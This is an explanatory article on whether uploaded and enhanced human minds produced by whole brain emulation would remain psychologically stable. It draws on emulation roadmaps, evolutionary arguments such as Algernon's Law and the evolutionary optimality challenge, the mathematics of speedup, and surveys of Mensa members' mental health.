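# The psychological stability of uploaded and enhanced human minds

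## What an uploaded mind is, and what it would mean for one to be stable

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for running a mind on a computer. An emulation is a computer model that behaves like a particular brain because it reproduces that brain's internal causal processes at a chosen level of detail. An uploaded mind, or upload, is the mind that an emulation of a human brain would have, and its biological original is the person whose brain was emulated. Nobody has emulated a human brain, but many who write on the subject expect that an upload could soon outgrow its original once it was running, because its operators or the upload itself could speed it up, enlarge it or modify it.

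Whether a human mind would stay stable through all this is an open question. *What safety problems are associated with whole brain emulation?*, a short entry on the AI risk website AISafety.info, says that life as an emulation would be a very strange experience for human psychology and that nobody is sure how the resulting brain would react. It adds that people with very high IQ have a higher risk of psychological disorders, so nothing guarantees that a process which recreates a human brain "with vastly more capabilities" would keep the relative stability of its biological ancestors. The entry also suggests that an emulation might serve as a safe template for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do the full range of human mental work) by inheriting a human way of thinking. An unstable emulation would be much less appealing for that purpose.

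AISafety.info offers the IQ link only "as an intuition pump", a philosopher's term for an example that makes a conclusion easy to picture without proving it, and gives no figure for the added risk. Its conclusion is also modest, since nobody could guarantee the outcome of an untried procedure even if very intelligent people were unusually calm. It is harder to establish how likely a breakdown is and what would cause it.

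### From a brain to a running model

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) divides emulation into three steps. First, researchers record activity in a living brain, using electrodes or fluorescent indicators that light up as neurons fire. They may also switch chosen neurons on or off and watch how the rest of the network responds. Second, after death, anatomists map the brain's structure. They fix the tissue chemically, slice it into sections often tens of nanometres thick, and image the sections with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron through the stack of images, and people correct its mistakes, to produce a wiring diagram of the neurons and their connections, called a connectome. Third, modellers write equations for the neurons and synapses, tune them until the model's activity matches the recordings, and connect the model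 to a simulated or robotic body that supplies sensory input and carries out movements.

The mapping step destroys the brain. If human uploading worked the same way, psychologists could not test an upload alongside its biological original, so they would have to rely on records from the original's lifetime to judge whether the upload had become less stable.

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish sharply between emulation and simulation, following a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A simulation matches a system's outputs by any means, while an emulation matches them by implementing the same internal causes. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on one person's diary. It can reproduce the diarist's style and opinions, but a diary holds far less information than the brain that wrote it. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the language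 model would most likely make up something plausible, whereas a true emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. The LessWrong page *Whole brain emulation* uses the term more loosely and includes a model built from personality tests and a person's writings among the suggested approaches.

The strict definition is the useful one for questions about stability. A program trained on the letters of an even-tempered woman will write even-tempered letters, but these don't show what her brain would do after a month of bad sleep, because nothing in the program corresponds to the parts of her that lack of sleep wears down.

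An emulation can meet the definition without closely matching the brain it came from. Zanichelli and colleagues treat the closeness of that match, called fidelity, as a separate quantity. They count a model as "whole brain" if it includes at least 90% of the neurons, so a model of a human brain, which has roughly 86 billion, could lack more than eight billion and still qualify.

Work on human brains is a long way from that threshold. The largest piece mapped so far at the level of synapses is about one cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, which Zanichelli and colleagues put at 0.00007% of the whole brain, and people had fully proofread 104 of its roughly 16,000 identified cells. Programmers have run human-scale simulations, but these were feasibility tests with simplified neurons and did not copy any particular person. AISafety.info's *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms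 of AGI?* lists what is still missing: scanners with enough resolution, the neuroscience to interpret the scans, and perhaps the computing power. Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick and colleagues consider measuring the living brain a bigger obstacle than computing, in a review described in The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*. There are also philosophical doubts, such as Mandelbaum's in *Everything and More* (2022) that a wiring diagram would leave out chemicals like serotonin and dopamine on which much of a person's psychology depends.

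Some current projects sound closer to uploading than they are. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a five-year plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists have yet to collect. The model's usefulness and feasibility are both in question. A digital twin in Zhang's sense also stays tied to a living person and is updated with new measurements of them. An upload would run on its own, and nothing would correct it if it drifted from the original. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, based on a year of research, predicts a first human emulation within decades but rules out the next few years. AISafety.info cites a median estimate of 2064 from Sandberg.

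### Four kinds of enhancement

Enhancement means any increase in an upload's capability over its original. The simplest kind is to run the same model on a faster machine. This leaves the network unchanged but alters the ratio between clock time and subjective time, which is time as the upload experiences it. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, describes a mind with twice the serial power of a brain, which might experience two seconds for each one of ours. He notes that even a 10% advantage adds up to more than an extra month over a year.

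Some sources describe much larger speedups, though their figures differ. AISafety.info mentions emulations that run thousands of times faster than a brain, while its page *What are the ethical challenges related to whole brain emulation?* describes an emulation living through hundreds of subjective years in minutes or hours, with no check on its wellbeing. At a thousand times brain speed, a subjective century takes about five weeks of clock time. To fit one into a single day, the emulation would have to run some 36,500 times faster than a brain. This difference would greatly affect how much time people had to notice that an upload was in trouble.

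More hardware does not always make a program run faster. Under Amdahl's law, which Sotala cites, if a fraction *f* of a program's work can run in parallel, *n* processors speed it up by a factor of 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*). With nine tenths of the work parallel and a thousand processors, the program runs just under ten times faster, because the last tenth must still run step by step. Sotala suggests that the surplus hardware could act as something like a larger working memory, the small store that holds what a person is currently thinking about. An upload with this enhancement could weigh a job offer with every clause of the contract and every alternative in mind at once.

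An engineer could also add neurons, for example to the regions of the cortex that handle planning. Sotala notes that brain size correlates with intelligence among rats, among humans and across species, and infers that more parallel processing power could make a mind more intelligent in general. This is weak evidence that enlarging an upload would help, because the brains in those studies reached their size through ordinary development, while the engineer would be adding neurons to a finished adult network that already holds habits and memories.

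The remaining kind is redesign, in which someone changes how a part of the mind works. Sotala suggests that an upload might alter its emulated neurons to mimic the effects of a drug or neurosurgery, or edit out the neural effects of boredom and fatigue. It might also acquire a new sense, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposed "codic cortex", which would perceive the structure of computer code the way the visual cortex perceives objects. Redesign is the least predictable of the four kinds, and Sotala expects it to be harder for uploads than for purpose-built AI, particularly if neuroscientists still don't fully understand the brain by the time uploading is possible. He adds that an upload could try modifications on thousands of copies of itself, test the copies at length, and delete those that turned out badly.

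### What stability means

Psychological stability is the ability to keep perception, mood, thought and self-control in working order, and to recover after a disturbance. Recovery belongs in the definition because events disturb even minds that work well. A widow who can hardly sleep or concentrate for two months after the funeral, but then returns to her work and friends, is stable. Someone who seems well for years, but then breaks down over a small setback and does not recover, is unstable.

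Mental disorder is a narrower idea, which psychiatric manuals define as a clinically significant disturbance of thought, emotion or behaviour. Most of the available data are on disorders, since doctors record diagnoses but not resilience. The diagnostic criteria are also based on a human pace of life. Psychiatrists diagnose major depression only after about two weeks of symptoms, and an upload running at a thousand times brain speed would experience two subjective weeks in twenty minutes.

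The standard for judging an upload's stability is its biological original. Many people have a mental disorder at some point, so an upload that suffered from depression might be an accurate copy of someone prone to it. The worry in AISafety.info's entry is that an enhanced upload would be less stable than its original would have been.

An upload can feel fine and still be unstable. Sotala describes an upload that deals with its distress over the deaths of its friends by giving itself the delusion that they are alive. He calls this wireheading, in which a mind changes itself so that it seems to be achieving its goals when it is not. Such an upload might be serene, but its grip on reality has failed, and so has its capacity to recover, since it may no longer want to repair itself.

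Three other questions often come up alongside this one. One is whether the upload is the same person as the original. Suppose that operators start two copies from a single scan, and that both stay even-tempered and keep their friendships for decades. Both are stable, regardless of which of them, if either, is the person who was scanned. Mandelbaum likewise distinguishes whether a copied connectome would preserve someone's psychology from whether it would preserve their identity.

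Whether an upload would be conscious is another question. AISafety.info raises the possibility that an upload is a "philosophical zombie", which usually means something that acts like a person but has no inner experience. Observers could still ask whether a zombie's reasoning stays coherent and whether its equivalent of low mood lifts, because stability as defined above concerns how well a mind functions. Consciousness does affect how much a breakdown matters morally, since a conscious upload could suffer on an enormous scale, while a breakdown in a zombie would be a malfunction, though possibly a dangerous one.

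An upload's values could also change, which is different from becoming mentally ill. AISafety.info lists as a separate danger that a fast emulation could amass great power, which has historically tended to corrupt humans. A corrupted ruler may think clearly and have no psychiatric disorder, and an upload could become depressed while still caring about everything its original cared about. Each kind of change can cause the other (mania can make a prudent person reckless with money and with other people), but evidence that an upload's values had stayed the same would not show that it was well.

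### Three claims to test

AISafety.info's few lines hold three separate claims, and evidence for one of them need not support the others.

Copying a mind may disturb it, even without any enhancement, if the emulation differs from the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues report that current models still largely omit neuromodulation, the chemical signalling that adjusts how whole groups of neurons respond and that many psychiatric drugs act on. They also warn that quite different settings of a model's neurons and synapses can produce similar overall activity, so matching some of the recordings does not prove that the model has the right mechanism. Whole-brain recordings in small animals last minutes to hours, while depression or psychosis can take months to develop, so an emulation could match all its recordings and still become unstable in its second year.

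A new way of living may disturb even a perfectly copied mind. The upload would wake without its old body. If it ran fast, it would find ordinary people almost too slow to talk to, as AISafety.info mentions. Its employer might save a copy of it while it was rested and motivated, delete the running version when it tired, and start again from the saved copy, a practice Sotala takes from the researcher Carl Shulman. Running faster is an enhancement by definition, but much of its effect would come from living conditions that cause loneliness or monotony, since the network itself is unaltered. Evidence about the effects of such conditions has to come from people whose circumstances changed drastically while their brains stayed much the same.

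The comparison with very high IQ supports only the claim that added capability may disturb a mind, and that support is limited. People with high and average scores differ in genes, upbringing and schooling as well as ability, and each grew up with the brain they have. Enhancement would change a single adult mind, perhaps within a day, and perhaps by far more than the difference between any two living people.

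### Reading the numbers on intelligence and disorder

Studies of the IQ link use the term general intelligence, or *g*, for what performance on different mental tests has in common. People who do well on vocabulary also tend to do well on number series and visual puzzles. IQ compares a person's test result with the results of people the same age, on a scale with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 15. A score of 130 is two standard deviations above the mean, and about one person in 44 scores higher.

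IQ ranks people against one another, so the scale has a practical upper limit. On the usual bell curve, about one person in a billion would reach a score of 190, which is six standard deviations above the mean. An upload vastly more capable than any human would have no one to be ranked against, so "IQ 1,000" has no meaning. Researchers can apply findings about people who score 130 or 145 to such an upload only by extrapolating.

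An odds ratio is the odds of a condition in one group divided by the odds in another, and 1 means no difference. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 people with high scores have an anxiety disorder, so their odds are 100 to 900, or 0.111. Of 1,000 people with average scores, 80 have one, so their odds are 80 to 920, or 0.087. The odds ratio is 0.111 divided by 0.087, or about 1.28. The high-scoring group has only two more cases per hundred people, a smaller difference than a reader might infer from the ratio. Odds ratios are more misleading when a condition is common. If 60% of one group and 40% of another have a complaint, the first group is 1.5 times as likely to have it, but the odds ratio is 2.25.

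Selection bias is the distortion that arises when the people in a study don't represent the group being studied. Suppose a town has 1,000 people with very high intelligence scores, and 100 of them have depression, the same 10% rate as among everyone else. When a club for the highly intelligent opens, half of the depressed high scorers join, hoping for company, and so do a fifth of the other high scorers. The club now has 50 members with depression and 180 without, so a survey of its members finds a depression rate of 22%. Compared with the rest of the town, that is an odds ratio of 2.5, even though intelligence and depression are unrelated there. If depression had instead kept people away from the club, the same survey would have made high intelligence look protective against depression.

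## Theoretical arguments: exact copying, speed and evolved trade-offs

Surveys of very intelligent people are only indirect evidence about uploads. A more direct approach is to ask what must be true of an emulation if it works as intended. Krzanowski and Krzanowski (2023), one a philosopher and the other a psychiatrist, take this approach in *Does whole brain emulation entail the emulation of mental disorders?* and conclude that an emulation of a healthy human brain could become mentally ill.

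### Copying a brain copies its weaknesses

Their argument has three premises:

1. Every mental function is something the brain carries out.
2. Human brains are prone to mental disorder.
3. An emulation reproduces every function of the brain it copies.

They conclude that the emulation will have the same propensity for mental disorder as the original brain.

The first premise rules out the possibility that mental illness lies somewhere a scanner cannot reach. If a man's panic attacks are something his brain does, a copy of everything his brain does will include them. Sandberg and Bostrom had already assumed this premise in their 2008 roadmap. Krzanowski and Krzanowski adopt it along with the roadmap's technical assumptions, such as that a computer could calculate every relevant brain function. They acknowledge that someone who thinks the whole body produces the mind would object, but they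 do not pursue the point.

That objection matters mainly for projects that leave the body out, which the roadmap permits. An underactive thyroid gland can make a person depressed. An upload with no simulated thyroid could not become depressed in that way, although its brain might react badly to having no thyroid hormones at all. If engineers emulated the body too, the copy would inherit the bodily causes of mental illness, and the conclusion would stand.

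The second premise is hard to dispute. Krzanowski and Krzanowski cite figures that 21% of American adults had a mental illness in 2020 and that 5.6% had a serious one. They use "propensity" to mean a natural tendency, which a brain can have without ever having been ill. They set aside emulations of people who already have a diagnosis, because an exact copy of a depressed brain would obviously be depressed.

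The third premise holds by definition for the emulations they have in mind, which reproduce everything about a particular person's working brain. But "function" can also mean only what an organ does when it works properly. A heart attack, for example, isn't a function of the heart. In that sense, an emulation could reproduce all of a brain's functions and leave out the capacity for illness. Krzanowski and Krzanowski rule this out with a stronger claim from the roadmap, that an emulation "will behave in the same way as the original brain", which would include its breakdowns. It would also be hard to copy only the healthy part, since the processes that teach a child to fear a hot stove can teach an adult to fear leaving the house.

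If the argument is right, an exact copy would be as prone to mental illness as its original, so the argument doesn't support the idea that an upload would be less stable. If a woman has a one in ten chance of developing depression over the next decade, an exact copy of her that lives through the same decade would also have a one in ten chance. The argument doesn't cover enhancement, because a mind with twice the working memory is no longer a one-to-one model of any brain. It does count against the hope that moving to a computer would by itself free a person from mental illness. A faithful copy would still be vulnerable, and an engineer would have to alter it to remove the vulnerability.

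Krzanowski and Krzanowski also suggest that emulations might have mental disorders that come from how they were built, since everything people build has flaws. Such a flaw could make an upload less stable than its original, which an exactly copied propensity could not. They do not develop this idea, adding only that disorders might remain even in a machine with "ten nines" availability, which works 99.99999999% of the time. Such a machine would be down for only about three milliseconds a year, but that reliability would not prevent the mind running on it from being depressed.

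Construction flaws are hard to reconcile with the third premise, because an emulation with faulty moods does not reproduce everything its original's brain did. In a real project, copied propensities and construction flaws would probably both cause disorders. If the copied propensity alone would make 10 uploads in 100 ill, flaws alone would make 5 in 100 ill, and the two acted independently, between 14 and 15 in 100 would become ill. A flaw might also remove a vulnerability. A model that lacked some of the brain's chemical signalling, as current models do, might be incapable of mania, but it might also be incapable of enthusiasm.

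### Running the same brain faster

Speed is the easiest enhancement to analyse, because a short piece of mathematics separates what it changes from what it leaves alone. Let *x* stand for the complete state of a brain at some moment, including the voltage of every neuron and the strength of every synapse. Let *u*(*t*) stand for the input that reaches the brain from the senses and the body at clock time *t*. The state then changes according to some rule *f*:

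d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*x*, *u*(*t*))

Nobody knows what *f* is for a human brain, but the argument works for any *f*. A copy that runs *k* times faster makes every change *k* times as quickly:

d*x*/d*t* = *k* *f*(*x*, *u*(*t*))

To see what this means for the upload, measure time by its own clock. Its subjective time is *τ* = *kt*, so each clock second contains *k* subjective seconds. Dividing both sides of the equation by *k* gives:

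d*x*/d*τ* = *f*(*x*, *u*(*τ*/*k*))

This is the same rule *f* that governed the original brain. Only the input has changed, since outside events now reach the upload *k* times more slowly. If the input were sped up by the same factor, the upload would go through the same states as the original brain would have, in the same order and at the same subjective pace. So if speeding up a mind harms it, the harm must come through the input.

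| Clock time | *k* = 10 | *k* = 100 | *k* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One second | 10 seconds | 1 minute 40 seconds | about 17 minutes |
| Eight hours | 3.3 days | 33 days | 333 days |
| One year | 10 years | 100 years | 1,000 years |

At *k* = 1,000, a colleague who hesitates for one second keeps the upload waiting for about 17 minutes, and one who sleeps for eight hours keeps it waiting for about 333 days. Twelve hours of daylight outside a window last 500 days. Speech becomes inaudible as well as slow. A man's voice vibrates about a hundred times a second, which for the upload is once every ten seconds, and people cannot hear anything much below twenty vibrations a second. Software would have to record each sentence and replay it at normal pitch, and a sentence that took five seconds to say would still take 83 subjective minutes to arrive. These calculations show only where the strain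 would come from, so judging whether a human mind could bear years of such waiting requires evidence about isolated people.

Engineers could remove the mismatch by running a simulated world at the same speed as the upload. A day there would feel like a day to the upload, and it could talk normally with other uploads running at the same *k*. Only its dealings with the outside world would still seem slow.

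This argument assumes that every part of the emulation speeds up by the same factor. Suppose the neurons run a thousand times faster but the simulated hormones stay at real-time speed. A stress hormone that normally takes an hour to clear would then take a thousand subjective hours, or nearly six weeks, to clear after a single fright. The brain's rule would no longer be *f*, because the neurons would have sped up relative to the hormones.

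Fast minds would have a similar problem controlling slow equipment. An upload might steer a robot arm by watching it through a camera, correcting errors at a rate *a* using images that are *d* seconds old. In the simplest mathematical model of this loop, errors die away only if *a* × *d* is less than π/2, or about 1.57. With *a* = 2 per second and a delay of 0.1 seconds, the product is 0.2 and the arm settles. If the upload runs ten times faster but the camera delay stays the same, *a* rises to 20, the product rises to 2, and the arm swings more and more widely. The upload could learn to correct errors more gently. This instability is mechanical, but moods also depend on feedback, and a loop that keeps someone calm could fail for the same reason.

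An unchanged rule also does not guarantee that a mind stays well for any length of time. If a person has a 1% chance of a severe breakdown in each year of life, an upload with the same chance per subjective year, running at *k* = 1,000, would have a 57% chance of at least one breakdown within a clock month. Its chance of getting through a clock year without one would be about 1 in 23,000. These figures are only an illustration, since real risks change with age and experience, but operators could easily mistake such frequent breakdowns for evidence that speed had damaged the upload. A fast upload would also soon be older, in subjective years, than any human has ever been. Human brains may have faults that would appear only after, say, 200 years of memories, and nobody has lived long enough to reveal them.

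### Why the brain may have no free upgrades

Enhancements that go beyond speed alter *f* itself, so the calculation above does not apply to them. The main theoretical worry about them comes from evolution. Yudkowsky (1996) states it in *Algernon's Law*: "Any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage." The law is named after the mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, which becomes brilliant after surgery and then declines and dies. Yudkowsky calls anyone whose mental enhancement has a drawback an "Algernon".

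Mutations keep producing variations in the human brain. If one simple change made people much cleverer without any drawbacks, it would probably have appeared many times among our ancestors. Those who had it would have left more descendants, and by now everyone would have it. Since nobody seems to, either no simple change has that effect or its drawbacks outweigh its benefits.

The drawback in Algernon's Law is having fewer descendants, and mental illness is only one possible cause. A gene that made people brilliant but delayed puberty might have died out on the savannah, but the delay would not matter to an upload. Algernon's Law is therefore a reason to expect some drawback from enhancement, but it does not imply that an enhanced mind would be unstable.

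"Simple" also has to mean simple for a mutation to produce. An engineer working on an upload could duplicate a million chosen neurons with one command. No mutation could do that, so natural selection has never had the chance to reject it. This removes the evolutionary reason to expect a hidden harm, but it also means there is no evolutionary evidence that the change is safe, since no ancestor ever lived with it.

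The online essay *What is Algernon's Law?* reports that some people treat the law as exact, others treat it as a loose guideline, and some extend it to every kind of biological enhancement. Yudkowsky, who wrote the law as a teenager, later said he would prefer to call it a principle. The looser reading seems right, because healthy people differ a great deal in intelligence, which would be surprising if selection had fixed it at a single best level.

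In 2011, the psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig gave a more detailed account of where the costs might come from. The Association for Psychological Science's *Why Aren't We Smarter Already?*, which describes their work, uses height as an analogy. It might be nice to be eight feet tall, but most hearts could not pump blood that high.

Some of the costs that Hills and Hertwig describe arise within a single task. Concentration is a good example. Someone who searches for ideas gets less and less out of each line of thought, but loses time whenever they switch to a new one. Let *F*(*t*) be what they gain by staying on one line for *t* seconds, and *T* the time it takes to switch. Their average gain per second is *F*(*t*)/(*t* + *T*), and it is highest when

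*F*′(*t*) = *F*(*t*)/(*t* + *T*)

where *F*′(*t*) is the rate of gain at the moment of leaving. In other words, the best time to move on is when the current line yields no more per second than the average. Hills and Hertwig illustrate this with *F*(*t*) = 1 − e^(−0.6*t*) and a switching time of five seconds. In that case, the best time to stay is about 2.9 seconds. A person who stays for ten seconds concentrates more than three times as long and gains about 36% less per second.

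Sotala suggests that an upload might edit out boredom and fatigue. Boredom is unpleasant, but it may help a person leave a line of thought that is no longer productive. An upload without it might work on a hopeless proof for a subjective year. Its self-control, which is part of psychological stability, would be worse than the original person's, though the upload would not necessarily be ill.

Improving one ability can also weaken a different one. Suppose two abilities share a limited resource, such as energy, and performance in each equals the square root of its share. An even split gives both a score of 0.707. If one ability gets 80% of the resource, its score rises by 0.187 to 0.894, while the other's falls by 0.260 to 0.447. Selection would tend to keep a brain near the even split, because any move away from it lowers one score more than it raises the other.

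An upload could avoid that trade-off if its operators added hardware for one ability without reducing the other's share. But more hardware would not help when the abilities themselves conflict. Hills and Hertwig note that people with large working memories often fail to notice their own name in a background conversation. A mind that shuts out distractions will miss some things that matter, however many processors it has. They also discuss Solomon Shereshevskii, a man studied by the psychologist Alexander Luria, whose memory seemed limitless. Shereshevskii found faces hard to remember because their expressions kept changing. Hills and Hertwig interpret his case as showing that a mind that cannot separate what matters from what doesn't has trouble forming general ideas. An upload with perfect recall might have the same trouble, even with unlimited storage.

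### A test for particular enhancements

*The Wisdom of Nature* (Bostrom and Sandberg, 2008) turns the evolutionary worry into a test called the evolutionary optimality challenge. For any proposed improvement, it asks why humans have not already evolved to be that way. The test treats evolution as a superb engineer and looks for places where that comparison fails, because a much less skilled human engineer might do better there.

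If nobody has a plausible answer, Bostrom and Sandberg advise great caution. If the best answer is that the change would do harm, they expect it to fail or backfire. If the answer explains why evolution would have missed even a real improvement, they give the change a green light. If several plausible answers conflict, the decision is a gamble. A green light removes only one reason for doubt, since the change could still have side effects unrelated to the evolutionary explanation.

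*The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) updates the argument and applies the test to a pill that improves long-term memory. If evolution could have produced the same effect and conditions haven't changed in a relevant way, people should expect the pill to reduce reproductive success somehow. When nobody can guess how, the hidden effect might be a serious illness that appears after a long delay, or a decline too subtle to notice or to blame on the pill. Bostrom and colleagues mention laboratory mice that also became more sensitive to pain when geneticists improved their memories. An upload's operators would have particular reason to worry about delayed or subtle effects, because a mind can become unstable long before anyone recognises it.

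Powell and Buchanan criticised the original argument in 2011. Bostrom and colleagues take this as a charge that the argument assumes evolution produces optimal results. They deny the charge, and add that overrating evolution would only lead people to raise too many alarms, so a change that still passes the test deserves more confidence. This is a good defence of trusting the test when a change passes, but they also concede that some of its warnings will be false alarms. A warning about an upload is therefore a reason to investigate and does not show that the enhancement would fail.

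### Which exceptions apply to an upload

Bostrom and Sandberg sort the acceptable answers into three groups: changed conditions, different goals, and limits on what evolution could build. They were writing about biological humans, but an upload differs from a hunter-gatherer far more than a modern office worker does, so the exceptions should apply more widely to uploads.

Changed conditions matter most for brain size. The brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, or 60% in newborns. For most of human history food was often scarce, and the width of the birth canal limited how large a baby's head could grow. Bostrom and Sandberg think a moderate increase in brain growth before birth or in infancy would pass their test today, since food is plentiful and surgeons can perform caesarean sections. Neither limit applies to an upload, which runs on electricity and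 has no skull, so the best explanations for why people did not evolve larger brains don't justify keeping an upload's network small. However, Bostrom and Sandberg's conclusion applies only to brains that develop at the larger size, not to adult networks with added neurons.

An upload's operators might wrongly use the exception to justify eliminating sleep, since sleep saves energy and an upload has energy to spare. Sleep has other, poorly understood functions, which is why Bostrom and Sandberg do not endorse drugs that keep people awake. An accurate emulation would reproduce whatever goes wrong in the brain during long wakefulness, so an upload that never slept might deteriorate as a person does. A fast one might do so within minutes of clock time.

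Changed conditions can also harm an unenhanced brain. Bostrom and Sandberg give the example of people who work indoors and don't get enough vitamin D, because human bodies evolved for life outside. A server would be even further than an office from the conditions humans evolved in. If human brains cope badly with it, leaving an upload unmodified would not be the safe choice, and some modifications would be closer to treatment than to enhancement. One candidate is a change to the attention system. Our ancestors needed to notice predators at the edge of their vision, but an upload wouldn't, so it might reasonably trade some of that alertness for steadier focus.

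The exception for different goals is the most relevant to mood. Natural selection favours traits that leave descendants, whether or not they make anyone happy. People soon get used to good fortune and want more, and jealousy, anxiety and despair may have helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce. Bostrom and Sandberg therefore approve of raising a person's normal level of happiness or reducing some of the painful emotions. An upload that no longer reproduces biologically would seem to need those emotions even less.

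Before making such a change, though, someone has to work out what the emotion did and be willing to lose that function. Romantic jealousy may have mattered mainly for reproduction, but anxiety also makes people check contracts, avoid dangerous strangers and notice when they are overworked. An upload would still face fraud and exploitation, so if its operators removed all its anxiety, it might feel wonderful and fail to protect itself. Reducing anxiety that was out of proportion to any threat would be easier to defend. The exception applies to an upload, but it has to be argued separately for each emotion.

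The third exception covers improvements that evolution could not have made. Some need materials that no animal could have evolved, such as silicon chips. Others are out of reach because evolution proceeds by small steps, and it cannot reach a better design if every step on the way makes things worse. Bostrom and Sandberg suggest that the human appendix survives for this reason. Losing it might be an advantage, but a smaller appendix is more likely to become infected, so evolution could not remove it gradually. An engineer could plan a set of changes and make them all at once. Evolution is also slow, so some useful variants may not have had time to spread. By Bostrom and Sandberg's figures, a recessive mutation that raises reproductive success by 0.1% would need 9,200 generations, or about 230,000 years, to spread from 0.01% of a population to half of it.

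Speed easily passes this part of the test, because living neurons cannot signal a thousand times faster than they do, so evolution could not have produced a brain that fast. A larger working memory is a harder case. An upload might use silicon to get one, but Bostrom and Sandberg warn that showing evolution lacked a particular tool isn't enough if it could have produced the same trait in another way. Evolution presumably could have given people somewhat larger working memories by changing the neurons that support them, so we still need to explain why it did not. If the obstacle was energy, an upload can go ahead, but if a mind that holds more in view becomes worse at deciding what to ignore, an upload would have the same problem.

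Most redesigns are in a weaker position, and Yudkowsky has since argued that making several at once would be especially risky. Each part of the brain evolved to work with the other parts as they are, so changing one part alters the conditions for the rest. A sixth modification might fail even if the first succeeded, because the earlier ones had used up the brain's tolerance for change. He also warns that some forms of madness might develop slowly, after the upload had passed its tests.

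He uses Williams syndrome as an illustration. This genetic condition makes people extremely sociable and leaves them with severe difficulties in reasoning about shapes and numbers. The anthropologist Terrence Deacon attributes part of this to the frontal lobes, which stay roughly normal in size while areas at the back of the brain shrink, so that signals from the front have too much influence. If Deacon is right, the balance between regions can matter as much as their size, and an engineer who enlarged only an upload's planning regions could upset it. But there are other explanations, and the syndrome also comes from missing genes and affects the brain from the start of its development.

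Brains are resilient in some respects, however. Some people recover lost abilities after serious injuries, and a network that can reorganise itself after damage might also adapt to a small addition, especially if it had time to adjust before the next. But injury was common in the past, so natural selection could favour brains that coped with it, whereas none of our ancestors experienced a sudden doubling of working memory.

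In a footnote, Bostrom and colleagues say that expecting to outdo evolution will become more reasonable as technology advances, and that a full understanding of the biological mechanisms involved would make their test unnecessary. A civilisation that could upload people would have very advanced scanners and computers, but it might lack that understanding. Krzanowski and Krzanowski take from the 2008 roadmap the assumption that engineers who understood a brain's parts and how they interact could emulate it without understanding how the whole brain works. If so, the first people able to edit a human mind neuron by neuron might still be unable to predict what an edit would do to it.

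## Studies of people selected for exceptional ability

Nobody can observe an enhanced upload yet, but psychologists can study the mental health of people who already have exceptional mental abilities. The popular belief that very clever people are prone to mental illness is based largely on one such study. In *High intelligence* (*Intelligence*, 2018), Karpinski, Kinase Kolb and colleagues surveyed members of American Mensa and found diagnosed mood disorders at nearly three times the national rate.

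### The American Mensa survey

Mensa is a society for people who have scored in the top 2% on a supervised intelligence test. About 20,000 of its American branch's roughly 55,000 members had agreed to receive invitations to research studies, and Mensa emailed them a link to the survey. Karpinski and colleagues analysed the 3,715 replies that were complete enough to use. The respondents were 53 years old on average, 60% were men, and more than 40% had earned over $100,000 in their best year.

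Respondents marked their conditions on a list and stated whether a professional had diagnosed each one or they only suspected it. The researchers could not recruit a similar number of people with average scores, so they compared the answers with published national rates.

| Condition | National rate | Mensa members, diagnosed | Mensa members, diagnosed or suspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mood disorders | 9.5% | 26.8% | 36.6% |
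| Anxiety disorders | 10.9% | 20.0% | 37.3% |
| Attention deficit disorders | 4.1% | 7.4% | 13.9% |
| Autism spectrum disorders | 1.0% | 1.2% | 6.3% |

Most of the excess came from depressive disorders, diagnosed in 25.8% of respondents compared with 6.7% nationally, and generalised anxiety disorder (persistent worry about many things), which affected 17.8% compared with 3.1%. Bipolar disorder was only slightly more common than nationally, at 3.3% compared with 2.6%, and diagnosed social anxiety was slightly less common.

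The autism result is much weaker than it looks in the paper. Karpinski and colleagues counted 44 diagnoses where the national rate predicted 37, and they give a probability below 0.001 that chance would produce such a difference. That probability can't be right, because if the true rate were 1%, a sample of 3,715 people would contain 44 or more cases about one time in seven. The sixfold increase in the last column comes almost entirely from people who suspected they were autistic, and the national rates don't include suspected cases.

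The depression figures are also hard to compare. The national figure of 6.7% is the share of people who have a major depressive episode in a given year, but a Mensa member who was diagnosed with depression at thirty and has been mostly well since might still report having it.

### Overexcitability and the "hyper brain, hyper body" theory

Karpinski and colleagues tested a theory based on the work of the Polish psychiatrist and psychologist Kazimierz Dąbrowski. He observed that gifted people reacted unusually strongly to the world, and called this overexcitability. It could affect movement, the senses, the intellect, the imagination or the emotions. Dąbrowski noticed mild depression, anxiety and tics among his gifted subjects, but he did not regard overexcitability as an illness and linked it to the development of personality.

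The "hyper brain, hyper body" theory proposes that highly intelligent people notice more and react more strongly, so they worry and brood, which makes depression and anxiety disorders more likely. For some, even a clothing label or an ordinary artificial noise is painful. The theory also proposes that constant minor stress keeps the body ready to fight or flee, which eventually upsets the immune system and leads to allergies, asthma and autoimmune disease. Inflammation can then worsen mood.

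The theory therefore predicts that very intelligent people will also have more physical illness, and the results of the American survey fit that prediction. A third of respondents had been diagnosed with environmental allergies such as hay fever, compared with about a tenth of the US population, and diagnosed asthma was twice as common as expected.

If the theory is right, clever people are harmed because they react so strongly. An upload might avoid this harm if its operators could enlarge its working memory without making the upload more sensitive. But the survey only counted conditions, and did not measure the sensitivity, worry or stress hormones that the theory says link them.

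### A second survey, in Europe

In *Bright, but allergic and neurotic* (2022), Fries, Baudson and colleagues repeated the survey with 615 Mensa members from the United Kingdom, Germany, Hungary, Switzerland and Austria. They registered their hypotheses before collecting data. They added conditions to the American questionnaire, and for each of 39 conditions they took a comparison rate from the largest suitable European study they could find.

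A risk ratio is the rate in one group divided by the rate in another. The two surveys gave these ratios for diagnosed conditions, compared with the general population:

| Diagnosed condition | Karpinski and colleagues, United States | Fries and colleagues, Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | 3.85 | 4.38 |
| Generalised anxiety | 5.74 | 3.82 |
| Bipolar disorder | 1.28 | 0.98 |
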